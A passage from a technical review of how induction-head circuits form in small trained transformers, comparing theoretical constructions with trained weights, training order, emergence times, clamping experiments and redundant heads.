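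| Muşat and colleagues, 19 numbers | Item–label pairs made of random vectors | Two disentangled layers, one head each | None | All zero | Every block is a combination of the identity and the position swap |
| Muşat and colleagues, 3 numbers | The same pairs with orthogonal vectors; query repeats the last item | The same | The other 16 numbers, held at zero | All zero | All three numbers of the induction circuit exceed ½ |
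| Musat and colleagues | Lists of blocks with interchangeable symbol pairs and random offsets | Attention only, any number of layers and heads | Token vectors, value and output matrices of the heads | Any point in the subspace | Weights stay in the subspace; 28 dimensions for two single-head layers |
| Bietti and colleagues | Sequences with trigger tokens, large alphabet | Two layers, one head each | All but three matrices | Trained matrices at zero | Approximate induction circuit after three steps |
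| Edelman and colleagues | Markov chains with two states | Two layers of linear attention | All but the first layer's position weights and the second layer's matching matrix | Near zero | Weights lean towards the induction circuit after two steps |
| Chen and colleagues | In-context $n$-grams | Two attention layers, several heads, feed-forward layer, normalization | One group of weights trains at a time | Each first-layer head leans towards a different distance | Heads copy recent symbols, feed-forward layer selects the relevant ones |
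| Wang and colleagues | Mixture of a fixed rule and an in-context lookup | Two attention layers | One layer trains at a time | Small | Fixed rule first, then the induction circuit |

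## Weights of trained models compared with the constructed weights

A disentangled transformer is the easiest model to compare with a construction, because every entry of its matrices has a fixed meaning. Nichani and colleagues trained such models with all the weights free, so gradient descent could have put large entries anywhere. They used ten symbols, sequences of length 20 and one head per layer, and trained for $2^{17}$ steps (about 131,000) on batches of 1,024 sequences. Each model has 5,700 weights, but the construction for a Markov chain uses only 38: 18 entries that link a position to the one before it, ten that match equal symbols and ten that pass the copied symbol to the output.

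### Disentangled transformers with all weights trained

Three blocks grew during training, and everything else stayed small. In the first layer, the block that compares positions with positions became the adjacency matrix of the hidden tree, with a large entry wherever one position is the parent of another. The second-layer block that compares the current symbol with the symbols fetched by the first head became an identity matrix, as did the output-matrix block that reads the symbol copied by the second head. The pattern was the same for Markov chains, question–answer pairs and a randomly drawn tree.

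The theorem assumes that the second layer starts with a weak matching rule. These models started with every weight at zero, so they had to learn the matching rule too.

The data also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Nichani and colleagues drew each row of the transition table from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random probabilities, with parameter 0.1, which puts most of the probability on one or two symbols and almost none on the rest. In a typical ten-by-ten table, the smallest entry is around $10^{-22}$. The theorem's constant $\gamma$ could then be at most about $10^{-21}$, and the guaranteed gap between the parent's score and the next best would be about $10^{-64}$. The theorem therefore guarantees practically nothing here, but gradient descent still found the tree. It probably did so because of the parent's information advantage, and the lower bound on the probabilities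 is probably a convenience for the proof.

To measure the match, Nichani and colleagues trained models on 20 random trees, again with 20 positions but with only three symbols. Each position had a parent with probability one half, chosen uniformly at random from the earlier positions. On average, the first head gave a position's parent 0.837 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across the trees. Evenly spread attention would give the parent about 0.14, so the heads had clearly learned the trees' structure.

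Still, about a sixth of the attention went elsewhere, where the construction sends none. The theorem allows a shortfall of order $1/T$, which would be 0.05 at this length if the hidden constant were one. The observed shortfall is about three times that, which is consistent with the theorem because the constant could be three and the theorem only covers long sequences. A measurement at a single length therefore can't really test the bound. Training the same kind of model at lengths 40 and 80 would be more informative, because the shortfall should halve each time.

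### One head per parent

The trained weights also match the construction when symbols have several parents, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The construction then uses one first-layer head per parent. The last position is an exception, because there the heads must fetch the parents of the next symbol, which isn't in the sequence yet. If each symbol depends on the previous two, those parents are the last two symbols of the sequence, so one head attends to the last position and the other to the position before it. The second layer then attends to earlier positions where both fetched symbols match this pair.

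Nichani and colleagues trained models on three such dependency patterns: the previous two symbols, the previous three, and the previous symbol together with one about halfway back to the start. In all three, each first-layer head attended to one set of parents, as in the construction. However, only three models were plotted, and each had exactly as many first-layer heads as there were parents, so there was no spare head that could duplicate another or do something else.

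### What came first, the theorem or the weights

Nichani and colleagues based their reduced model on trained weights they had already examined. With ten symbols and 20 positions, it fixes 5,390 weights and leaves 310 to train. The large entries in the theorem's weights are therefore in the right blocks by design, so their placement can't count as a successful prediction.

The contents of the blocks are only partly a better case. The theorem derives the adjacency matrix from the gradient, and nothing in the reduced model forces that matrix to appear in the blocks. The theorem also covers far more trees than anyone has plotted. But the adjacency matrix was visible in the trained weights before the proof existed, so the theorem explains a known result.

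A real prediction would concern something nobody had examined when the theorem was written. One candidate is how attention is divided among the wrong positions. In the earlier example with sticky and alternating sequences, the position three back scores 0.41 and the position two back scores zero. If the proof describes the gradient correctly, the position three back should receive more attention than the position two back.

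Muşat and colleagues worked in a similar order. They designed their simplified architecture after examining an ordinary trained transformer, and they chose the three numbers in their second theorem after seeing which ones grew. Their 19-number result depends less on these observations than the three-number result does, because it follows from symmetry, whichever circuit the model learns. They checked it by training all the weights of the disentangled model on sampled batches of 512 sequences. With 16-dimensional vectors the model has 7,168 weights, and their plots for lists of 4, 8 and 16 pairs show the predicted blocks.

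### Agreement in a model with 17 trainable numbers

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) compares weights in an even more constrained model, which has only 17 trainable numbers. The task has three symbols and sequences of length 100, and each symbol depends on the previous two. Nine of the numbers are in the first layer, where each of three heads has one weight for each of the last three positions. Seven more, in the feed-forward layer, determine which combination of the fetched symbols the second layer compares. The last number sets how strongly the second layer favors a match. Everything else is fixed, including the rule that the second layer looks for equal symbols and copies the symbol at the matching position.

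Training these groups one after another, as in the theorem, produced final weights that agreed with the construction. The combination "one back and two back" received nearly all the weight in the feed-forward layer, the first two heads concentrated on those two positions, and the strength of the match kept growing. The third head barely changed, which makes sense because the feed-forward layer had learned to give it almost no weight.

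The part of this result about the heads is weaker than it looks, because the heads started close to the construction. Each head began with a weight of 3 on its assigned position and 0.01 on each of the other two, which the softmax turns into 91 percent of the attention on the assigned position. Training only sharpened this pattern. The choice of combination is more informative, because all seven of those numbers started equal.

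Chen and colleagues also trained all the weights at once, in a model that adds query, key and value matrices to the first layer. Each head started with a weaker bias toward its assigned position than before, which works out to 57 percent of its attention. The heads again concentrated on the right positions, but the feed-forward layer did not isolate the correct combination, which ended with a share of about 0.6 while two others kept about 0.2 each.

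How much this matters depends on which combinations keep the rest. If they are "one back" alone and "two back" alone, an earlier position that matches both recent symbols still gets the full score, and the predictions hardly change if the second layer is strong enough. If one of them includes the symbol three back, a position also scores higher for matching that symbol, which is irrelevant to the answer.

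The added matrices seem to support the simplified model. The query and key matrices of the first head stayed close to zero, which leaves the position weights in charge, and the value matrix became a multiple of the identity. Chen and colleagues take this as a justification for leaving the query and key matrices out and fixing the value matrix at the identity. But all three matrices started as 0.001 times the identity, and that start explains a good part of the outcome:

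- The query and key matrices enter the scores only as a product, so the gradient on each is proportional to the other. With both at one thousandth, they would move slowly even if they were useful.
- The prior treats the three symbols alike, and so does a multiple of the identity. By the relabelling argument from the symmetry proofs, the diagonal entries of the value matrix then stay equal to each other, and so do the off-diagonal entries, apart from sampling noise. Training only had to settle two numbers. The diagonal one grew from 0.001 to 0.07, while the other stayed small.

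Starting these matrices at random values of ordinary size would be a much better test of whether the model needs them.

### Agreement measured by recall

Bietti and colleagues face a different difficulty. They represent tokens and positions as random vectors, so a matrix that contains a perfect previous-token head looks like noise when printed as a grid. Their construction stores pairs of vectors. For the previous-token head it is

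$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

where $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$. Because these vectors are nearly orthogonal, $p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_{t-1}$ is close to one and the score for any other pair of positions is close to zero. The induction head's matching rule and the output step are sums of the same kind, over pairs of tokens.

The recall of a trained matrix is the share of the pairs it should contain that pass a test. For each pair, the test multiplies the matrix by one vector and checks whether the correct partner gets the highest score among all the candidates. With 256 positions, guessing would give the previous-token matrix a recall of well under one percent, so a high recall is strong evidence that the matrix contains the pairs. It is much weaker evidence that the matrix contains nothing else, because the correct partner can win by any margin and a matrix with 16,384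 entries could contain plenty of other structure that these 255 tests would miss.

They also froze the vectors for tokens, positions and outputs at their random starting values, along with the first head's value and output matrices and the second head's value matrix. They replaced both query matrices with the identity. They trained only one attention matrix per layer, the second head's output matrix and a linear feed-forward layer. The data were sequences of 256 characters with letter statistics from Shakespeare. In each sequence, some characters act as triggers, and each trigger is always followed by the same character.

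When the feed-forward layer was removed and the loss counted only predictions after triggers, the three attention-related matrices learned the constructed pairs, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The previous-token matrix learned the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because the head only has to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early in the sequence.

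This explanation is sensible. In their task, one match gives the answer with certainty, so later matches add nothing. In the in-context Markov chain task, however, every further match improves the estimate, so getting the late positions right also lowers the loss. The construction is the same for both tasks, but the loss depends more strongly on some of its entries than on others.

When Bietti and colleagues put the feed-forward layer back and trained on all the predictions, the trained weights matched the construction slightly less well late in training. In the construction, the feed-forward layer stores the ordinary letter statistics and the induction head handles the triggers. The trained output matrix and feed-forward layer moved away from that division, probably because the feed-forward layer also receives the induction head's output and can use it to detect whether the current character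 is a trigger in this sequence. If so, the model departed from the construction because a different solution worked better. Bietti and colleagues had described their construction as hypothetical from the start.

They also trained a standard two-layer model with nonlinear feed-forward layers, for which they report attention patterns instead of recall. The first head always attended to the previous token. The second head was active only on the triggers if these were the same in every sequence, and on any repeated token if the triggers varied. The construction has the same difference, because its matching rule stores only the tokens that can be triggers.

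### Ordinary attention-only transformers

In an ordinary transformer, the heads add their outputs to a shared residual stream, and individual entries of the weight matrices have no meaning on their own. Muşat and colleagues trained such a model on lists of eight labeled items followed by one item whose label the model has to produce. The model has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and separate query, key, value and output matrices. It also learns the vectors for its 32 tokens and 32 positions. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, which gives the model about 34 million weights for a very small task. They trained it for 300 steps with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

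To read these weights, they express them in terms of the vectors that can actually occur in the stream. Before the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is the sum of a token vector $t_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. The first head's score is therefore a sum of four terms:

$$(t_i + p_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(t_j + p_j) = t_i^\top M t_j + t_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M t_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. Each term depends only on which tokens or positions are involved. A table with 64 rows and 64 columns, one for each token and each position, therefore contains everything needed to compute any score in the first layer.

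The first head then adds a weighted sum of the vectors $W_O W_V t_j$ and $W_O W_V p_j$. This adds 64 directions, so the second layer's table has 128 rows and columns. The second head adds another 128 directions, because it can copy either the original vectors or the first head's output. The output table has a row for each of the 32 tokens and a column for each of the 256 directions. This translation is exact because the stream is always a weighted sum of these vectors. The tables contain about 29,000 numbers, which describe what the 34 million weights do on every possible input.

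| Table | Size | Where the large entries are | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer scores | 64 × 64 | Position with position, just below the diagonal | Each position attends to the one before it |
| Second-layer scores | 128 × 128 | Token with the token fetched by the first head, on the diagonal | The query attends to the label whose item it matches |
| Output | 32 × 256 | Tokens copied by the second head, on the diagonal | The model predicts the copied label |

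One diagonal or subdiagonal dominates each table, and together they make up the induction circuit. The first layer's subdiagonal has no gaps, even though only labels need to attend back to their items. This is because Muşat and colleagues started each list at a random place among the 32 positions, so the same position can hold an item in one sequence and a label in another.

Small values are scattered over the remaining entries of the tables, and Muşat and colleagues attribute some of them to the random starting weights and batches. Averaging the tables of several models trained from different seeds would test this, because random noise would shrink while the effect of a weak but systematic second mechanism would remain.

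This is the strongest match in weights among these experiments. Nobody froze a block or gave a head its position in advance, and the data fall outside the theorem, which assumes new random vectors for every sequence. But the model is unusually wide. Its 256 directions fit easily into 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by only about 2 percent. Muşat and colleagues describe a disentangled stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary one, so their model, though ordinary in form, is close to the disentangled case.

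Nichani and colleagues tried a much narrower model, with 30 dimensions for ten symbols and 20 positions. That is one dimension for each symbol and position, leaving none for the heads' outputs. They fixed the token and position vectors at random values, and random vectors overlap by about 18 percent at this width. They also put a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers. The first head's attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, was again close to the adjacency matrix.

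This match is encouraging, but it covers only one head's average attention. Averaging over many sequences hides any attention that depends on the particular symbols, and the average contains no information about the second layer. In the random tree, positions without a parent also departed from the theorem, attending to the first token of the sequence instead of spreading their attention evenly. This may well be harmless, since there is nothing useful to fetch for such a position.

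### What the equivalence theorem covers

The equivalence theorem of Nichani and colleagues partly connects the two kinds of model. Its proof converts an ordinary attention-only transformer into a disentangled one using the same change of basis that Muşat and colleagues use to read their weights. This conversion works at any width, so anyone can apply it to a trained attention-only model and compare the result with the construction. Converting a disentangled transformer into an ordinary one requires a wide residual stream. For ten symbols and 20 positions, that means 120 dimensions, four times as many as in the narrow model above. That model also has a feed-forward layer, which the theorem doesn't cover in either direction.

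More importantly, the theorem covers what the two architectures can express, and gradient descent can still move differently in each. A single score shows why. A disentangled transformer stores the score as one number $a$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ changes it by $-\eta g$. An ordinary transformer stores it as a product $a = qk$ of a query weight and a key weight. Gradient descent changes $q$ by $-\eta g k$ and $k$ by $-\eta g q$, so for small steps the product changes by

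$$\Delta a \approx -\eta g\,(q^2 + k^2)$$

If $q$ and $k$ are both 0.01, the score changes 5,000 times more slowly than in the disentangled model. If both are 3, it changes 18 times faster. Scores with large weights therefore tend to increase their lead over the others, which doesn't happen when each score is a single number. If both weights are zero, the score never changes. Nichani and colleagues could start their disentangled experiments from all zeros only because they merged the query and key matrices. Bietti and colleagues, who replaced the query matrices with the identity, acknowledge that this changes the gradient dynamics.

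An ordinary transformer also can't adjust one entry of its tables at a time. A gradient step that raises the score between positions 5 and 4 also changes the score of every other pair whose vectors overlap with those two, slightly at 2,048 dimensions and noticeably at 30. The first head's value matrix appears in several tables, because it determines both what the second layer can match and what the output layer can read. In a disentangled transformer, these tables are separate weights, each with its own gradient.

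Another restriction on heads in practical models is that their queries and keys are usually much shorter than the residual stream. A head with eight-dimensional queries and keys can only produce score tables of rank eight or less, while a clean diagonal for 32 tokens has rank 32. The head may still work, because the softmax only needs the correct entry to be clearly larger than the others in its row, but its weights would look quite different from the construction, even after the change of basis. Muşat and colleagues avoided this restriction by giving their heads the full 2,048 dimensions.

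## Whether training follows the path the proofs describe

Several proofs reach the same induction circuit, but its parts are learned in different orders. Nichani and colleagues train the first attention layer and then the second. In the three gradient steps that Bietti and colleagues analyze, the output weights learn first, then the second attention layer, then the first. In Edelman and colleagues' proof, the second layer learns in step one and the first layer in step two. These orders can't be distinguished from the final weights, so the comparison has to use what happens during training.

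### Why the proofs disagree about the order

The previous-token head improves the prediction only through the induction head's matching rule, which helps only if the output weights pass on what the induction head copies. If a later part of this chain is at zero, the earlier parts get no useful gradient.

The output weights can start learning before the induction head has learned where to attend. While its attention is spread evenly, the head copies an average of the context, which includes the right answer. The matching rule can also start learning before there is a previous-token head, because evenly spread attention in the first layer still includes the previous symbol in its average. Training that starts with weights near zero should therefore learn the output weights first, then the matching rule, then the previous-token head.

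Nichani and colleagues get the opposite order because they freeze the second layer's weak starting match, $\beta_0$, while the first layer trains. Unlike the gradient on the matching strength, the first-layer gradient is proportional to this tiny number. In the earlier example with sticky and alternating sequences, the average score at position 4 is 0.26 before any training, and this average pushes the match up. If both layers trained together and $\beta_0$ were 0.001, the second layer would move first.

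The theorem still holds, because it only concerns the procedure it states. But the training order comes from the proof technique and probably doesn't describe even the paper's own experiments, which start with every weight at zero. The first layer therefore can't begin to build a previous-token head until the weights in the later parts have moved away from zero.

| Proof | Order | What produces it |
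|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | First-layer attention, second-layer attention | Output fixed; weak match supplied and frozen during the first stage |
| Bietti and colleagues | Output weights, second-layer attention, first-layer attention | Attention starts even; the proof takes one step on each matrix in turn |
| Edelman and colleagues | Second-layer match, first-layer positions | Output fixed; the first layer's signal depends on the match |
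| Muşat and colleagues, 3 numbers | Output, match, previous-token attention | All three start at zero and train together |

The measurements support the backwards order. Bietti and colleagues tracked how quickly each matrix learned its pairs and found that the model learned the output associations before the attention patterns. Edelman and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement in their models to the same dependence between layers, in which the first layer's learning signal grows as the second layer approaches its correct weights.

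Their analysis also predicts that during training the first layer will develop a bias toward looking back an odd number of positions, even though only one step back is useful. They found this bias in real transformers with relative position embeddings, which encode the distance between two positions. The scores in the sticky and alternating example follow the same pattern. This is much better evidence for the theory than another previous-token head at the end of training, because the circuit gives no reason to expect the bias, which arises along the training path and is absent from the ideal final weights.

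### Emergence times in the three-number model

Muşat and colleagues go further and prove how long each part takes. In their three-number model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the first head's attention from a label to its item, $\beta$ is the strength of the second head's match, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the output copying. For a list of $N$ item–label pairs, the loss is

$$L = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \frac{\gamma^2\,(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

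Here $s$ is the query's attention to the correct label divided by its attention to any other position. At the start, all three numbers are zero and $s = 1$.

The output number $\gamma$ changes first. An even average over $2N$ items and labels contains the right label with weight $1/2N$, which gives a gradient of $1/N$. The model soon learns to output this average, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

The signal for $\beta$ is diluted twice. The correct label has fetched its item with a weight of only about $1/2N$, and the query in turn gives that label only $1/2N$ of its attention. The gradient on $\beta$ is therefore about $1/2N^2$. The gradient on $\alpha$ is smaller still at first, because it is tied to $\beta$:

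$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{2N-2}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

For a long list, the fraction is close to one, so $\alpha$ stays near $\beta^2/2$. When $\beta$ reaches ½, $\alpha$ is only about 1/8.

In the solution to these equations for large $N$, $\gamma$ passes ½ at time about $0.7N$, $\beta$ at about $0.96N^2$ and $\alpha$ at about $1.7N^2$. These times agree with the theorem, which gives their order and growth rates but not the constants.

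The theorem defines the circuit as present once all three numbers pass ½, but at that point the model hasn't started to solve the task in any practical sense. With 100 pairs, the query gives the correct label 0.504 percent of its attention, compared with 0.5 percent if attention were spread evenly. The quadratic law still holds for the drop in loss. Growth accelerates because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each grow faster as the other gets larger, and the same equations put the drop at about time $2.5N^2$. For 100 pairs, the loss stays on a plateau until roughly time 25,000, then drops in a small fraction of that time.

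Muşat and colleagues checked the law by measuring emergence times for different list lengths, and found that the total time followed a quadratic curve. However, they ran this test inside the three-number model, with all the theorem's data assumptions in place. Under those assumptions every sequence has exactly the same loss, so even sampling adds no noise, and the test is close to solving the three equations on a computer. It usefully checks the algebra but provides very little evidence about ordinary training.

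They also lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from ½ to 0.1, to make the two easier to tell apart. In the large-$N$ equations, $\alpha$ takes about 1.8 times as long as $\beta$ to reach ½, but more than 4 times as long to reach 0.1.

The quadratic law also depends on the whole list containing only one useful pair. In the in-context Markov chain task, the number of positions that match the current symbol grows with the length of the sequence, and each adds to the signal, so there is no good reason to expect the same law.

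### Training with only three or four numbers free

Runs that compare the full model with a restricted one provide a better link to ordinary training. Muşat and colleagues trained their disentangled transformer on lists of 16 pairs, first with all 28,672 weights free and then with everything outside the three numbers held at zero. The loss and the three numbers followed very similar curves in both runs, though the circuit appeared slightly earlier in the restricted one. They plot the same comparison for lists of 8 and 32 pairs.

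So the other weights have little effect on how quickly the circuit forms. This supports using the three equations to describe the full disentangled model, including the order of learning. The obvious next step would be to measure the emergence time in full runs over a wide range of list lengths.

In the follow-up paper, Musat and colleagues did a similar experiment with four numbers. The fourth, $\delta$, measures how strongly the model uses a memorized list of fixed symbol pairs. The full model has about 50,000 weights, but in the restricted run they removed everything except the four numbers after each training step. The training curves again closely matched those of the full model.

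They also cut the trained full model down to chosen parts. The full model correctly answered 77 percent of questions that require the context. It answered 75 percent with only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ left, and at most 5 percent with any one of those three removed. Keeping just the four numbers lowered the training loss from 1.41 to 1.06, so the remaining weights were slightly harmful.

The researchers picked the numbers for these restricted runs after seeing which ones grew, and a restricted model has no other circuit available. The runs show that the chosen parts can develop on their own, but they can't show why training produced those parts or that it would do so again from another starting point.

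### Stored associations and the delay they cause

In the four-number experiment, the model learned the memorized pairs before the induction circuit. This makes sense because $\delta$ can reduce the loss by itself, while the induction circuit needs three numbers to grow together. Bietti and colleagues saw the same order in their letter data, where the model learned the general letter-pair statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly.

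Musat and colleagues prove that once the memorized pairs are in place, the induction circuit's gradient falls to the fraction $f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$. This fraction was 28 percent in the earlier example, with 10 percent rare symbols and 20 percent unusual partners. If that reduction applied from the start of training, the circuit would take about 3.6 times as long to form.

Repeating the relevant pair in a long context counteracts the suppression. In this example, four occurrences instead of one would slightly more than cancel it, since $4 \times 0.28 = 1.12$.

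The published run barely tests any of this. Musat and colleagues made 90 percent of the symbols rare and apparently gave the common ones no variable partners, so the predicted fraction is 0.9. They report only one run, and a 10 percent loss of gradient is hard to see by eye in a single run. The run does support the claim about order, since the model learned the memorized pairs first even though only a tenth of the symbols had one.

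A fair test would need a much larger common vocabulary, perhaps a thousand symbols, and several values of $f_r$ and $f_v$. Rerunning the experiment with fewer rare symbols wouldn't be enough, because the proof assumes that the memorized partner of the current symbol never appears elsewhere in the context by chance. Without that assumption, there is an extra error of order $n f_c/V_c$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the context, $f_c$ the share of common symbols and $V_c$ the number of distinct common symbols. The experiment used 4 context pairs and 16 common symbols, so with 90 percent common symbols the error term would be around 0.23, almost as large as the predicted 0.28.

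Some direct evidence suggests that an easy solution can delay the circuit, though it concerns a different easy solution. On the in-context Markov chain task, Edelman and colleagues' models first predict all symbols equally, then predict from how often each symbol has occurred, and only later use what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. When the researchers changed the training data so that symbol frequencies were useless, the models learned the correct solution faster, even when tested on the original data.

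This can be reconciled with the three-number model if the output weights learn to copy quickly and the transformer then relies on symbol frequencies for longer than necessary. In the three-number model, copying an average of the context is a necessary first step, but it takes only a tiny share of the total time.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses clamping to test which part of the circuit causes the delay, since the order in which the parts appear doesn't establish this. Clamping means holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. If it gives a model one part of the circuit from the first step, the change in the loss curve shows how much that part was delaying learning.

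Each sequence has two images of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one of the two characters again, and the model has to give its label. The labels change from sequence to sequence. The model is a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. It first learns to guess between the two labels in the context, which gives 50 percent accuracy. Its accuracy stays at that level for a while before the model suddenly learns the task.

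In a toy problem, a model has to learn three vectors, and its prediction is their product. If all three start small, each one's gradient is tiny because it is multiplied by the other two, so the loss stays flat before dropping suddenly. The sudden drop still occurs if one vector is held at its correct value, but if two are, the third converges along a smooth exponential curve. A smooth curve therefore suggests that only one part is left to learn, while a plateau suggests that several parts that depend on each other are still unlearned.

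The experimenters applied this to a model with a single induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Correct first-layer output | Match and copying | Sudden drop, a bit over a third as long |
| Correct induction-head attention | Copying | Smooth exponential |
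| Copying | First layer and match | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
| Correct first-layer output and copying | Match | Close to exponential |

They conclude that three interacting subcircuits cause the sudden drop: the first layer attending to the previous token and copying it forward, the second layer matching queries to keys, and the second layer copying the label to the output. This reading is reasonable, but none of these clamps leaves only the first layer to learn. There is therefore direct evidence that the matching and the label copying are each a single, smooth part, but the same claim about the first layer is an inference.

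In the second row, supplying the previous position hardly changed the curve, which suggests that finding it is not the main obstacle, although Nichani and colleagues put most of their effort into that step. But these sequences are only five tokens long, so there are few positions to choose from. In a list of 100 pairs the signal is far weaker, and the same clamp might help a lot.

The experimenters had to clamp activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. When they froze a first layer taken from a fully trained model and trained only the second layer, learning was much faster if the frozen layer came from a model with the same starting weights than if it came from a different seed. All these frozen layers contained working previous-token heads, but the heads wrote their results into different directions of the residual stream, which the second layer had to find. A disentangled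 transformer removes this problem by design, so proofs that use one leave out a step that noticeably slows training in an ordinary model.

Clamping also gives different results from the more common method of measuring each part at checkpoints of a normal run. The copying part seemed to appear suddenly when the experimenters measured it at checkpoints, but it improved smoothly from the beginning when they supplied the match and trained the copying alone. In a normal run, the copying part gets a weak training signal until the match works, so its measured progress mostly reflects how well the other parts work.

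#### Why the copying part matters

Many of the proofs assume that copying already works. Nichani and colleagues fix the output step in their reduced model, as do Edelman and colleagues. The clamping experiments suggest this is a significant omission. Adding more character classes delayed the sudden drop because the match took longer to learn, though copying did not. Adding more labels also delayed the drop, but because copying took much longer to learn, with no effect on the match.

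A theory with fixed copying can't explain why extra labels delay training, because it leaves out the process of learning to copy, which causes the delay. The three-number theorem includes this process but predicts that it takes only a small share of the training time, which seems wrong for a model with many labels. The mismatch probably comes from the data. Muşat and colleagues use new random vectors as labels in every sequence, so symmetry reduces copying to one number that every example helps to train. An ordinary model with fixed labels has to learn the correct output for each label, and it sees each one less often when there are more of them.

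### A rival explanation of the sudden onset

In the accounts so far, the circuit appears suddenly because learning each part depends on the others. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) get a sudden onset in a single attention layer, without any such dependence. Their model is trained on correct answers to output the previous token at every position, so the head gets a direct training signal for the task that a previous-token head performs in the induction circuit.

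This analysis uses a Bayesian calculation instead of following gradient steps. It finds the most probable attention pattern given $P$ training sequences and a prior that favors small weights. When $P$ is small, the most probable pattern is even attention with small weights. As $P$ grows, the benefit of copying correctly comes to outweigh the prior's penalty on larger weights.

With softmax attention, the change is a jump. For the right position to get half the attention in a sequence of length $L$, its score has to exceed the others by about $\ln L$, and the prior penalizes the square of that score. A pattern halfway between even attention and sharp copying incurs much of the penalty for little of the benefit. Even attention is therefore the better solution until the number of sequences $P$ reaches a critical value, about 300 in the paper's main example, where sharp copying becomes better.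 The critical value grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$, so going from 25 to 50 tokens nearly triples it.

With linear attention, the model starts to attend evenly and then shifts gradually toward copying as $P$ increases. Networks trained with Adam closely matched both predictions. The simplified model of Edelman and colleagues also drops the softmax, so it may get the order of learning right but misrepresent how sudden each step is.

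The two explanations concern different kinds of sudden change, so they conflict less than they seem to. The jump that Lavie and colleagues describe happens as the training set grows, and each point on their curve is a separate model trained to the end. The plateau in the three-number model happens within a single training run. Muşat and colleagues generated new sequences for every step when they trained their ordinary transformer, so a shortage of distinct examples can't explain a plateau there. The Bayesian theory doesn't justify treating the sequences seen so far as a growing training set.

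Lavie and colleagues also note that finding a growth law for emergence times doesn't show whether a model underwent a true jump or a fast continuous change, since both can follow such a law. Under the equations of the three-number model, the loss falls quickly but continuously.

The missing clamp would help separate the two explanations. An experimenter would supply the match and the copying and leave only the first layer to learn. If the waiting account is right, the loss curve should then be smooth. A remaining plateau would mean that the softmax head has a threshold of its own. Short sequences would make a plateau hard to see, so the test should use contexts of at least a hundred tokens. To test the Bayesian account, a second experiment would train two-layer models to the end on fixed training sets of different sizes. If the account carries over to the full circuit, the previous-token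 head should be absent below some number of sequences and nearly complete just above it.

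## Redundant, mixed and superposed attention heads in small trained transformers

In most of the convergence proofs, a single head does each job in the induction circuit, and models trained with exactly as many heads as the construction needs learned fairly clean versions of that circuit. Most transformers, even small ones, have spare heads, and the usual training loss doesn't penalize a model for spreading one job over several heads or giving one head several jobs.

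*What needs to go right for an induction head?* gives the most detailed evidence on spare heads. Its two-layer model has eight heads per layer, but the image-labeling task needs only one per layer.

### Eight induction heads for one job

The experimenters measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention from the last position to the correct label minus its attention from that position to the wrong one. All eight heads showed some induction behavior. Head 3 was the strongest and emerged first.

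They then ablated the trained model in two ways, removing either a single second-layer head or all but one. Guessing between the two labels gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Second-layer heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
| All except Head 3 | About 1 percentage point lower |
| Only Head 3 | About 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |
| Only Head 5 | 65% |

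When each head is tested alone, Head 3 can almost do the task and several weaker heads do better than guessing. But removing only one head at a time makes Head 3 look nearly useless and seven other heads look useless.

Removing one head at a time doesn't reveal the redundancy because accuracy depends only on which label gets the higher score. Suppose Head 3 adds 6 to the correct label's lead and each of the other seven heads adds 1, for a total of 13. Without Head 3 the lead is still 7, which gives the correct label a probability of 99.9 percent. Removing a weak head leaves a lead of 12. No single removal changes the answer, although the seven weak heads together contribute slightly more than Head 3. In the real model the lead varies between sequences, so removing Head 3 does cause a few errors.

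The experimenters describe the heads as additive because the loss kept falling as they switched the heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, and also fell steadily when they left Head 3 off throughout. These results show that each head helps, but additivity requires a head to contribute the same amount whichever others are active. Measuring each head's effect on the label scores would test this more directly.

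Among the 40 second-layer heads in models trained from five random initializations, those with higher induction strength performed better alone. Pruning studies had already found similar redundancy in larger language models, so the redundancy probably isn't specific to the image task.

It is less clear whether the weaker heads specialize. They might form to correct the mistakes of Head 3, which on its own gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If so, they should do unusually well on those sequences, but Head 5's accuracy drops from 65 to 56 percent on them. Those sequences seem to be harder for every head.

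A second test gave each head perfect attention, so that only its copying could fail. Head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. The heads may specialize in different labels, but Head 3 made only 58 errors in total, and the experimenters consider the evidence inconclusive.

Because of this redundancy, testing for a predicted circuit by removing one head at a time would give a negative result for nearly every induction head in this model, even though the model does use an induction circuit.

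### Many-to-many wiring between the layers

The first layer has three previous-token heads, Heads 1, 2 and 5. To find out what each group of first-layer heads contributes, the experimenters removed the group's output while holding either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors at their normal values. The removal can only damage what the second layer copies when the attention patterns are fixed, and can only damage the matching when the value vectors are fixed.

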